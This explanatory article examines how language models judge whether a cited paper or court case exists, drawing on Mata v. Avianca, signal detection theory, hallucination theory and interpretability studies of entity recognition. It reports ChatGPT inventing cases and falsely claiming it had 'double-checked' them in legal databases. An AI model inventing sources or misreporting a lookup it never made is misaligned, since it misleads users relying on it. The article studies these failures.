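# How language models judge whether a cited document exists, and the cues that mislead them

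## What a model has to go on when asked whether a document is real

An existence judgement is a language model's verdict on whether a cited document, such as a paper, book, court case or quotation, is real. A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which text comes next. Chatbots built on such models sometimes cite works that nobody wrote, and readers wary of this often ask a chatbot to check a reference. Unless its developer has connected it to a search tool, the model cannot consult a library catalogue or court register. It still answers, based on what it retained from training and on how the reference looks.

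In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit in a federal court in New York, ChatGPT wrongly confirmed that a case it had made up was real. Avianca argued that Roberto Mata had sued too late, and his lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for cases to counter this argument. It produced several, including the nonexistent *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 appeals decision. Castel (2023), *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, the judge's ruling on the lawyers' conduct, records that Schwartz asked, "Is Varghese a real case". ChatGPT answered that it "does indeed exist" and that the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis carried it.

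Schwartz gave two accounts of when he asked the model whether the cases were real. His May affidavit strongly suggested that he had asked before filing, while his June declaration said he asked after the court had threatened sanctions. Castel took the changing story as a sign of bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, a colleague and their firm. Whichever account is true, the model's answer was wrong. Schwartz also listed what had made the cases convincing: proper captions, judges' names from the right places, detailed facts and legal analysis that sounded authentic. None of these features establishes that a case exists. The court's clerk settled the question by checking the records, which show no party called Varghese since electronic filing began in 2010. The page number and docket number cited for *Varghese* belong to other cases.

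### Writing, judging and looking up

That story involves three different tasks. ChatGPT wrote a citation, ChatGPT later judged the citation from memory, and Schwartz tried to look it up. He entered the citation on a website, found nothing, and told himself that the case might be unpublished or on appeal. Applying evidence about one of these tasks to another requires an argument, though people often do it without one.

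ChatGPT's reply about *Varghese* included the phrase "Upon double-checking", which described a lookup when it had only judged from memory. Willison (2023), in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, pointed out that ChatGPT had no way to double-check anything. Many current chatbots can search, but that doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, asked the free version of ChatGPT to find a paper that does not exist, and it confirmed the paper from a web page that merely cited it.

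Without search, a model relies on parametric memory, which is whatever it can recall from its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) contrasts this with activation memory, which holds the text the model is currently processing. When a user pastes a reference into a prompt, the whole reference is in activation memory, but the weights may hold nothing that corresponds to it. The weights also contain no list of documents that the model could check for a missing entry, so it answers "no" either because it fails to recall the document or because something about the reference is odd.

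A model's failure to recall a document is weak evidence that the document doesn't exist. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and separated what a model has stored from what it can recall when asked. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the preceding text from the original passage. The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without step-by-step reasoning. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from little-read pages but could directly recall only 63.3% of those it had stored, compared with 84.6% for popular pages. The study tested encyclopedia facts, not bibliographic records, but most papers are more obscure than most Wikipedia pages, so a model may well fail to recall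 a real paper that was in its training data.

The same experiments give some reason to expect judging to be easier than writing. Questions that reversed the order of the source text were harder for nearly all the models to answer freely, but no harder than direct ones when the answer appeared among four options. So a model can recognise an answer that it cannot produce. However, a model judging a lone citation can't assume it is real, as it can assume that one option in a multiple-choice question is right.

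Models also tend to remember only some of a citation's details. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 write 100 computer-science references and checked them by hand: 15 were entirely right, 17 matched no known paper, and 68 matched a real paper but got details wrong. Among those 68, titles and first authors became more accurate fairly early as a paper's citation count rose. Co-authors and journal names became more accurate only at roughly a thousand citations, and the accuracy of the year showed no relation to citation count. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that models gave a correct first author and invented the rest. For the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses were fabricated references. Both studies tested how models write references rather than how they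 judge them. If judging draws on the same incomplete memory, as seems likely, a reference with the right title and first author can match everything the model remembers even when the other details are wrong.

### What counts as not existing

In his order, Castel goes through the cases cited in the fake *Varghese* opinion. *Holliday v. Atlantic Capital* does not exist, and the page cited for it contains a dispute involving Maxwell House. *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is the name of a real 1996 Supreme Court decision, but the fake opinion gives a different court, a different volume and the year 2008. *In re Rimstat* is real and correctly cited, but it deals with sanctions for attorney misconduct, not the bankruptcy question for which *Varghese* cites it.

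Tay calls a citation to a non-existent work a "ghost reference", and a citation to a real work that doesn't support the claim "citation unfaithfulness". Checking whether a work exists can catch only ghost references. For example, a model that says *Rimstat* is real is correct, even though the argument that relies on it is worthless.

References with wrong details are harder to classify. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) audited the bibliographies of 50 survey papers and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012. Nine were "chimeric", meaning that each part was plausible and some parts came from real publications, but together they described a publication that doesn't exist. One gave the correct preprint number of a real paper called Self-Refine, but with an invented author list and a lengthened title. This could be seen as a real paper badly cited or as a fake with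 a real number attached. İlter counted it as a fabrication, but counted real, identifiable works with an altered title or author name as metadata errors. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) uses a different rule. Its "mysterious" citations include real papers with reworded titles, even where the authors and location are right. The same reference could therefore count as a bad citation in one study but not as a fabrication in the other. Anyone scoring a model's judgments needs to choose a rule first. A workable one treats a reference as invented when no single document fits both its title and its authors, and scores wrong details on an identifiable work separately.

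### Four outcomes and a refusal

With the status of the document fixed, a yes-or-no verdict can come out in four ways.

| | Model judges it real | Model judges it invented |
|---|---|---|
| Document is real | Correct acceptance (hit) | False rejection (miss) |
| Document is invented | False confirmation (false alarm) | Correct rejection |

The terms in brackets come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how well people pick out a signal from noise. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* applies the same grid to people sorting true news from false. Studies of citation checkers usually treat fabrications as the signal, because those are what a checker is looking for. Their detection rate is the share of fabricated citations that the checker flags, and their false positive rate is the share of real citations that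 it flags. A "false positive" in those studies is therefore a false rejection in this table.

Some answers neither confirm nor deny that a document exists. The National Institute of Military Justice's post *using ai to create a legal document be careful out there* reproduces ChatGPT's reply to a query about *Solorio v. United States*, a 1987 Supreme Court decision. ChatGPT said it had no specific information on the case and suggested that the case might have emerged after September 2021, the model's training cutoff. This is a false refusal, in which a model declines to discuss or use a real document because it doubts that the document exists. It is not a false rejection, because ChatGPT never called the case fabricated. A tally of yes and no answers would miss false refusals, though they help the user no more than false rejections do.

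### Measuring what a cue does

Verdicts also vary from one attempt to the next. When Willison repeatedly asked ChatGPT to summarise *Varghese*, the same prompt sometimes yielded a realistic fake summary and sometimes an apology for finding nothing. It therefore makes sense to speak of the probability that a model judges a document real, and to ask what moves that probability. A cue is any feature of a reference, or of its context, that does so. For a cue *c* and documents of status *e*, either real or invented, the effect is

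Effect(*c*, *e*) = P(judged real | *e*, *c* present) − P(judged real | *e*, *c* absent)

Every cue has two effects to measure, one on real documents and one on invented ones, and a study that reports only one effect is incomplete. The following hypothetical numbers show why.

| Invented figures | Cue absent | Cue present | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real documents judged real | 60% | 80% | +20 points |
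| Invented documents judged real | 20% | 40% | +20 points |

The cue reduces false rejections of real documents from 40% to 20%, but it doubles false confirmations of invented ones. A test using only real documents would miss the second effect and suggest that the cue helps. On an even mix of real and invented documents, the model is right 70% of the time with or without the cue.

Signal detection theory puts numbers on this. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas. Let H be the share of real documents judged real, F the share of invented documents judged real, and z the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

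sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity (d′) is the ability to tell real documents from invented ones. The criterion measures how reluctant the model is to say yes, with positive values indicating reluctance. In the invented table, d′ is 1.09 in both columns, while the criterion moves from +0.29 to −0.29. The cue has made the model more willing to say yes, but no better or worse at telling real documents from invented ones. If the model had still accepted 60% of real documents while its acceptance of invented ones rose to 40%, d′ would have dropped to 0.51, meaning the model had become worse at telling them apart.

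d′ can change even when both acceptance rates rise by the same number of percentage points. If the rate for fakes had risen from 5% to 25%, and the rate for real documents from 60% to 80% as before, d′ would have fallen from about 1.90 to 1.52. It's safest to report both acceptance rates so that readers can calculate d′ themselves.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show how readily a model says yes. Dong and colleagues compared how well two small models decided when to use a software tool. Their balanced accuracies were nearly identical, 0.65 and 0.64, yet one rarely used the tool and the other used it on most examples. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found that system prompts change how readily models refuse requests more than how well they tell unsafe requests from safe ones. A similar shift occurs in people. *Re-examining the bad news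 game* describes a meta-analysis of Bad News, a game intended to teach players to spot misinformation. In all but two of the cases analysed, the game made players more sceptical without making them better at telling true headlines from false ones. A chatbot told to watch out for fake citations might likewise reject more citations, both real and fake, without getting better at telling them apart.

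### Changing one thing at a time

Real and fabricated references differ in many ways at once, so counting a model's errors doesn't reveal which cue caused them. In a small pilot, *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) had Claude and Gemini check references that included ten fabrications. Claude caught all ten, and Gemini missed one whose title closely resembled that of a real publication. The resemblance is an obvious possible explanation, but a single miss can't confirm it, because the reference's authors, venue or year could also have misled Gemini.

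A matched-pair test varies one field of a reference while keeping fixed whether the document exists. For example, a tester invents a paper and writes two references to it, identical except that one names a celebrated researcher and the other an unknown one. After checking that neither version exists, the tester asks the model about each many times in the same words, then repeats this with many other invented papers. The average difference in how often the model accepts the two versions is the effect of that name on invented documents.

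A cue's effect is harder to isolate with real documents than with invented ones. If an experimenter swaps the author of a real paper, the reference no longer describes a real paper correctly, so its status changes along with the cue. The experimenter can instead show or withhold a true field, such as the venue, although withholding it also removes information. The experimenter can also vary the context, for example by adding a remark that the paper is recent when it is. For a cue like an author's death, the experimenter has to compare different real papers matched on topic, age and citation count. This comparison is weaker because the papers may still differ in other ways. Effects on false confirmation are therefore easier to establish than effects on false rejection.

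A test of whether a model can recognize real references should also control for the wording of the question. Dong and colleagues asked 16 models each question in two versions, one in which "yes" meant acting and one in which "no" did. In four of the models, most of the apparent reluctance to act was a preference for the word "no". An existence test can control for this kind of preference by asking "Is this reference real?" and "Is this reference fabricated?" equally often.

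### When a cue deserves some weight

A matched pair measures how much a model uses a cue, but not how well the cue predicts the right answer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), a study of models judging whether a human or an AI wrote a text, takes this distinction from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who separated the validity of a cue from a judge's use of it. Human readers, for example, take first-person pronouns as a sign of a human author, a plausible but mistaken assumption.

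For documents, a cue's validity depends on where the references come from. Suppose the cue in the invented table is a well-known author. If all the real documents in a pile have one and none of the fakes do, the model accepts 80% of the real documents and 20% of the fakes, so it is right 80% of the time. If instead the fakes have well-known authors and the real documents don't, the same model accepts 60% of the real documents and 40% of the fakes, and its accuracy drops to 60%.

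Bayes' rule gives the weight that a cue deserves:

odds of being real, given the cue = prior odds × P(cue | real) ÷ P(cue | invented)

A cue twice as common among real references as among invented ones should move a model from even odds to two to one that a reference is real. This is legitimate but weak evidence, which justifies leaning towards "real" but falls far short of justifying "does indeed exist". The *Varghese* opinion contained a similarly weak cue that it was invented. One of the three judges on its supposed Eleventh Circuit panel was a senior judge of the Fifth Circuit. Judges sometimes sit as visitors on other courts, so this didn't prove the opinion was fake, but it was a fair reason to check.

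A cue is spurious when it shifts the verdict without settling whether the document exists. Such a cue fails once its usual correlation with real documents breaks, as it often does in fabricated citations. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes real venues attached to titles that no index contains, and plausible surnames from the right discipline recombined into author lists that belong to no paper. Each part of the citation looks correct by itself. Among references like these, a respectable venue or a familiar surname is about as common on fakes as on real citations, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to one. A model that still gives such a cue its old weight will judge nonexistent documents to be real.

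## How recognising a name comes to stand in for knowing that a document exists

A language model learns to write references and to judge them through the same training. Developers first train a base model to predict text from a large corpus (pretraining), then adjust it to behave as an assistant (post-training). In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining leads models to write falsehoods even if the corpus contains none. They reason that a model that can't tell true statements from plausible false ones will also write false ones.

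### How judging errors become writing errors

Kalai and colleagues divide plausible statements into a valid set V and a set of errors E. They then imagine a test, Is-It-Valid. Half of its items come from the training text, which they assume to be entirely valid, and the other half are random picks from E. A base model can take this test without answering any questions, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the statement counts as accepted. The result is

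rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × (rate of errors in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are far more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the training text that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's own output that does. Pretraining tends to make this gap small.

To prove this, suppose the model accepts a fraction f of all the errors. Each has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model writes them at a combined rate of at least f. Suppose it also rejects a fraction r of the training text. If the model is calibrated, roughly a fraction r of its own output also lies below the threshold. At most |V|/|E| of that output can be valid, because there are only |V| valid statements and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors. The model therefore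 writes errors at a rate of about f + r or more, which is twice its judging error rate of (f + r)/2. A model that misjudged 15% of the test items would write at least 30% falsehoods, minus the two corrections.

References fit this setting well, because unpublished but plausible combinations of author, title and journal vastly outnumber real ones. Under the inequality, a model that judges badly must produce invented text, but a model that invents references may still be good at judging them. "Judging" here also means comparing a probability with a threshold, which may not match what a chatbot answers when a user asks whether a paper is real. So the theorem doesn't imply that ChatGPT had to confirm *Varghese* after inventing it.

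### A paper that appears only once

Some facts follow patterns that a model can learn, as spelling does. Others, such as birthdays, are arbitrary, and a model that never met the fact has to guess. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues tie the error rate to the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(number of wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

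where N is the number of training examples. A birthday question has 364 wrong answers. If 20% of the birthday examples are singletons and N is a billion, the two middle terms come to about half a percentage point each, so a calibrated base model gets at least about 19% of birthdays wrong.

The singleton rate matters because it estimates how much the corpus is missing. It doesn't imply that the model will get wrong the particular facts it saw once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of observations seen exactly once to approximate the chance that the next observation will be new. If a fifth of the birthday examples are singletons, the next birthday to come up has about a one-in-five chance of being absent from the corpus, in which case the model can only guess it.

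The same reasoning applies to papers. A model may well memorise a paper that its corpus mentions only once. But if many papers in a field appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. The model has no more information about those papers than about invented ones with equally plausible titles. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title, with the wrong year.

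However, most papers probably appear more than once. Kalai and Vempala (2023), whose *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* contains an earlier version of the theorem, point out that even uncited papers turn up on CVs, university pages and several indexes. Very recent papers are the exception. Kalai and Vempala conclude that the statistics of pretraining give models no reason to invent references, and they suggest limited model capacity as another possible cause. The recall failures that Niimi and Calderon and colleagues found also suggest another cause, since they affected facts that the models had stored and papers with far more than a handful of citations. The singleton argument therefore explains errors about brand-new papers well but is weaker for errors about older papers.

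### Why assistants guess

These bounds apply to calibrated base models. Under the theory, "I don't know" is a valid answer, so a model that always gave it would make no errors. Post-training could teach models to give it when appropriate, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers' tests discourage this. They examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose such a test asked whether a reference was real, and a model was 60% confident that it was. Answering "yes" would earn 0.6 points on average, and admitting uncertainty would earn nothing. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, the deduction is 9 points, so "yes" would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points and the model would do better to abstain.

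Assistants do sometimes decline to answer, though, so something in them must separate the questions they attempt from the ones they don't.

### Finding recognition in the hidden states

Researchers have looked for this something in a model's hidden states. A hidden state is the vector of numbers that a layer of the model computes for a token, which is a word or part of a word. The individual numbers are hard to interpret, because a model represents more concepts than it has numbers to hold them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

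x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, each a is the strength of that entry in this hidden state, and b is a constant. Training penalises the autoencoder for rebuilding x inaccurately and for using many entries at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers then read the texts on which an entry is active and guess what it represents. They can test the guess by steering, or adding a multiple of d to the hidden state while the model runs, and seeing whether the model's answers change.

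Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied this method to two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked the models for facts about each, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then searched for dictionary entries that were active on one group but not the other, and chose those that separated the two groups best across all four types of entity.

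The search found one entry for known entities and one for unknown ones. In the smaller Gemma, the entry for known entities is active on "Michael Jordan", *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", while the entry for unknown ones is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

The unknown entry seems to mark a failure to recognise a name, whether the thing is obscure or made up. Those examples make it look like a detector of things that don't exist, but Ferrando and colleagues selected it using real players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata about which the model got every fact wrong.

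Ferrando and colleagues tested the models on the titles of 283 real songs released after the training cutoff. The unknown entry was active on 53% of them in the smaller Gemma, 55% in the larger one and 76% in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The known entry was active on 6%, 22% and 13%.

A famous title is easier to complete than an obscure one, but the entries seem to measure more than how predictable the text is. On ordinary web text, Ferrando and colleagues found that the correlation between either entry's activity and the predictability of the token never exceeded 0.07.

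### What steering changed

Ferrando and colleagues next steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B as it responded to 100 questions about unknown entities. Without steering, the model refused to answer some of them. Pushing its hidden states along the unknown direction raised refusals to almost 100% for all four entity types, and removing that direction from the model's weights cut refusals sharply. Pushing along the known direction lowered refusals only slightly.

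In one example, when steered towards "unknown", the model refused to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. In another, when steered towards "known", it invented an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had declined to answer about without steering.

These pushes were strong, roughly twice the size of the hidden state. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama, where pushing along the known direction didn't reduce refusals at all. So there is better evidence that failing to recognise a name causes refusals than that recognising one causes invention.

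The same directions also affect how the model recalls facts. When a model answers a question about a player, it first combines the parts of the name at the name's last token. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, then retrieve facts about the player from that token. Steering Gemma 2 2B towards "unknown" made these heads attend less to the name, even for players the model knew, and steering towards "known" had the opposite effect. In the larger Gemma model, the strongest "unknown" direction barely reduced attention to the name.

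Ferrando and colleagues ran one experiment that comes fairly close to testing an existence judgement. They asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an entity, and compared how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no". It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities. Steering towards "known" slightly strengthened this lean, and steering known entities towards "unknown" weakened it. The question was about Gemma's knowledge rather than whether the entity was real, but falsely confirming that an entity exists would require the same lean towards "yes".

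### How recognition switches off a refusal

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in more detail in the company's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They approximated parts of the network with 30 million features, similar to the dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder, and followed how these features influenced one another.

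Lindsey and colleagues first tested the model with a made-up name, Michael Batkin. When the model continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and declined to answer. The difference comes from a group of "can't answer" features, which appear to be active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. They are strengthened by features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be active by default when any name appears. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the features behind the refusal, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

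On this account the model doesn't need a reason to doubt an unfamiliar name. Doubt is the starting point, and recognition removes it.

They then asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It offered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the model said it couldn't confidently name one. The known-answer features were inactive for Batson, and activating them made the model invent an answer. For Karpathy, several of these features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model refused to answer.

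Recognising Karpathy's name was thus enough to stop the model from refusing, even though it named a paper he didn't write. The paper is real, but a reference listing Karpathy as its author would be a fabricated citation that combines a familiar name with a familiar title.

This account covers a handful of prompts in one model, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge its gaps. They had to change the features' strengths by large amounts to get interesting effects. Contrary to what the account predicts, activating the unfamiliar-name features didn't make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published examples where it worked.

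Not every model refuses by default, either. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. It refused 147, all about events after its training cutoff. It gave wrong answers to two-thirds of 153 obscure questions from before the cutoff, and refused none of those. This model attempts an answer by default, and a sign that the question is recent seems to trigger its refusals.

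Kazei also steered the model. Under strong steering towards refusal, the model began its replies to nearly all the questions it had answered wrongly with a phrase such as "As of", but only 30% of the replies ended as refusals. Strong steering the other way turned 77% of its former refusals into wrong answers. Steering revealed little hidden knowledge behind the refusals. Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude and refused 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions it failed to answer correctly. Kazei attributes such differences to post-training. Whether a model refuses a question about an unfamiliar paper or answers it confidently may therefore depend on who trained the model and how.

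### Famous, obscure and invented names

To separate familiarity from existence, a test needs real but obscure names as well as famous and invented ones, because famous names are both familiar and real. Brzezinka (2026) used all three in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, a study of Bielik, a family of Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. For athletes, cities, writers and musicians, he collected 42 famous names, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones that follow Polish word patterns. He then asked the models, in Polish, who or what each was.

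A linear probe, which is a simple classifier, separated famous names from invented ones using a model's hidden states from before it began its answer. The probe's AUC was 0.99 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. It also separated famous athletes from obscure real ones, scoring at least 0.998 in every model. If the probe had picked up existence, it should have struggled with this second task, because both groups exist.

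Obscure and invented athletes were harder to tell apart, with probe scores between 0.82 and 0.91, still well above chance. Brzezinka suggests that the invented names may have unusual letter patterns, or that the obscure ones may be slightly familiar. The same doubt applies to probes trained on real and fabricated citations. Brzezinka also warns against using a related signal that takes less computation to tell obscure things from nonexistent ones, since it "reads familiarity, not existence".

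A model can also recognise a name and still invent the details. The smallest Bielik model's hidden states separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly, but the model gave fully correct answers about none of the 42 famous ones, and the largest did so for 19. The grading was strict, since all five of a model's answers about an athlete had to be right.

The signal also may not affect what the model does. The Bielik models refused twice across 2,520 answers about athletes. The forum post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* similarly reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to abstain.

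Brzezinka gave the same prompts to Google's Gemma-4-12B to see whether only Bielik behaved this way. Gemma did refuse, and he counted the athletes for whom it refused all five times.

| Athletes | Refused all five times | Answered at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Famous | 7 of 42 (17%) | 35 of 42 (83%) |
| Real but obscure | 28 of 42 (67%) | 14 of 42 (33%) |
| Invented | 24 of 42 (57%) | 18 of 42 (43%) |

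The model's refusals did not track whether an athlete existed, since it refused the obscure real athletes about as often as the invented ones, and not at the rate of the other real athletes. It refused four more obscure athletes than invented ones, which could easily be chance, but the difference between 7 and 28 could not be.

How well the model seems to tell real athletes from invented ones depends on which real athletes are tested. If any answer about an athlete counts as treating that athlete as real, the model's sensitivity (d′ in signal detection theory) is 1.15 for famous versus invented athletes, which suggests a fair ability to tell them apart. For obscure versus invented athletes, d′ is −0.25, no better than guessing. Both calculations use the same 24 refusals of invented athletes. Leaving out the obscure athletes would therefore overstate the model's ability to tell real people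 from fictional ones.

The counts are rough because Brzezinka identified Gemma's refusals by searching for set phrases, and an earlier phrase search of his had missed both of Bielik's refusals. He chose athletes who are famous in Poland, but Gemma gave fully correct answers about only a few of them, so it may not have recognised some of the seven it refused. The smaller Gemma-4-E4B didn't consistently refuse any athlete. The experiment also can't separate familiarity with a name from confidence about the facts, because the two usually go together. Both are different from whether a person exists, since the obscure athletes are real but the models lack both familiarity with their names and confidence about the facts.

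### From athletes to documents

None of these experiments involved asking a model whether a document exists. Brzezinka tested names of people and cities, and Kazei tested factual questions. Ferrando and colleagues included films and songs, which have titles as documents do, but mostly asked for facts about them. Only Lindsey and colleagues dealt with academic papers, and they asked the model to name one, which is a writing task. These results can explain how models judge whether documents exist only if several assumptions hold.

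A reference has to trigger recognition the way a name does. This is plausible for a famous book or court case, but less clear for an ordinary paper, whose title consists of common technical words that appear thousands of times in other combinations in the model's training data.

Recognising one part of a reference also has to carry over to the whole. Karpathy's was the only name in the prompt, so nothing there could conflict with the recognition. A model judging a full reference also sees a title, co-authors and a venue, and an unfamiliar title might bring back the doubt that a famous author's name had removed. Only a direct test can settle how much an author's fame matters in a complete reference.

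Recognition then has to favour the answer "yes". The circuit in Claude controls only whether the model answers, and "no, he didn't write that" is also an answer. A model that recognised Karpathy and also recalled who wrote the ImageNet paper could confidently reject the pairing. Recognition is dangerous mainly when the model lacks that further knowledge, as the smallest Bielik model did for the famous athletes. Ferrando and colleagues found that Gemma leaned towards "yes", which suggests that a model would answer "yes" in that case, but steering changed this lean only slightly.

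A model that doesn't recognise a paper may stop at a false refusal, as ChatGPT did with *Solorio*. For a false rejection, it must also conclude that the paper doesn't exist. The wording of a refusal can blur this distinction. Claude replied that it "cannot find a definitive record" of Batkin, which sounds like the result of a search, though it had only failed to recognise the name.

If this holds for documents, models should tend to accept invented references with familiar names and to doubt real papers that few people have read. They should also correctly doubt invented references full of unfamiliar names, but only because the names are unfamiliar. A fair test therefore needs obscure real documents and invented ones with famous authors, since familiarity happens to give the right answer for famous papers and obscure fakes.

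## Well-known authors and frequent names

The author's name is often the part of a reference a model is most likely to recognise, because a prolific researcher's name appears in many papers, news stories and university pages, while a title belongs to one work. If a model treats a reference as real because it recognises the name, as happened with Karpathy, it could accept an invented title attributed to a famous author or reject a real paper by an unknown one.

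Language models can't recall who wrote most real papers. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 real papers and asked who wrote them. They pooled the names in each answer with the true authors and counted the share that was wrong or missing. That share was above 98% for all three models on papers with at most two citations, and fell to 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek and 17% for Claude on the most cited papers. The prompt didn't let the models decline, so these figures measure recall, not how often a chatbot would give a false author unprompted. Rarely cited papers made up 37% of the 1.92 million papers from which Zhong and colleagues drew their sample.

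GPT-4o did far better when it only had to pick the right author list out of four. Even for the least cited papers, it scored 79% after a correction for lucky guesses. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the model has stored much more about authors than it can recall. But a model can often guess correctly from the names alone, which could explain some of that success.

### Knowing and guessing from a name

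Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of the Swedish children's author Astrid Lindgren. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have recalled where she was born or inferred it from her Swedish-sounding name. The answer is correct either way, so it doesn't prove that the model had learned anything about her.

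Their method, PrISM, separates exact recall from guesses of this kind. They gave models the names of invented people, about whom the models had nothing to recall. They classed an answer as a shortcut based on the name or the wording if it fitted a known bias and ranked among a model's top three for at least five rewordings of the prompt. They collected more than 8,000 such completions for each of three older models, GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2. They also re-examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL had completed correctly and that earlier researchers had treated as recall. The model had probably used a shortcut for 510 of them.

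Exact recall depended on the models' middle layers, while shortcuts and unstable guesses depended more on late layers at the last token before the answer.

The same shortcut could have helped GPT-4o choose between author lists. A list of Indian names suits a paper on monsoon rainfall in Kerala, whether or not the paper was in the model's training data. Zhong and colleagues took the wrong lists from the same field, but a field such as medicine is broad. When they built the wrong lists with real collaborators of the first author, GPT-4o did worse but stayed far above chance, so it had probably memorized something about many of these papers.

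A model that accepts *The Brothers Lionheart* as a book by Lindgren may have learned that the book exists, or it may be taking a shortcut and judging only whether the title suits her. In the second case, it would also accept an invented title about two brothers on a Swedish farm. A test that used only her real books would give the model full marks either way. Rewording the question wouldn't do much to distinguish the two cases, since a guess based on her name tends to stay the same.

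### Real and invented court cases

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, asked four models from 2023 whether particular legal cases exist. Their main experiment used 5,000 real cases from each of three levels of the US federal courts, so "yes" was always the right answer. A supplementary experiment used invented cases with plausible parties and the right kind of citation, such as *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*. Judging a model requires knowing how often it says "yes" to real cases and how often it says "yes" to invented ones. The table shows the share of each kind that each model judged real when the prompt contained no worked examples.

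| Model | Supreme Court: real / invented | Appeals courts: real / invented | District courts: real / invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80% / 0% | 76% / 3% | 83% / 7% |
| GPT-3.5 | over 99% / 66% | over 99% / 80% | over 99% / 97% |
| PaLM 2 | 95% / 17% | 98% / 67% | 98% / 71% |
| Llama 2 | 70% / 0% | 84% / 0% | 76% / 0% |

GPT-3.5 classified nearly every district court case as real, whether it was real or invented, so it scored very well on the real ones. Dahl and colleagues describe GPT-4 and Llama 2 as biased the other way, toward denying that a case exists. Both did reject many real cases, but GPT-4 accepted about 80% of the real cases and at most 7% of the invented ones, a difference that bias alone can't explain. On appeals cases, GPT-4's sensitivity (d′) works out to about 2.5, compared with 1.9 for GPT-3.5.

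The invented party names may have made GPT-4's task easier. "SolarFlare Technologies" sounds fictional, so a model could reject the case from the name alone. Llama 2's verdicts changed with the prompt, and it rejected every real case when Dahl and colleagues added three worked examples. These models are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest.

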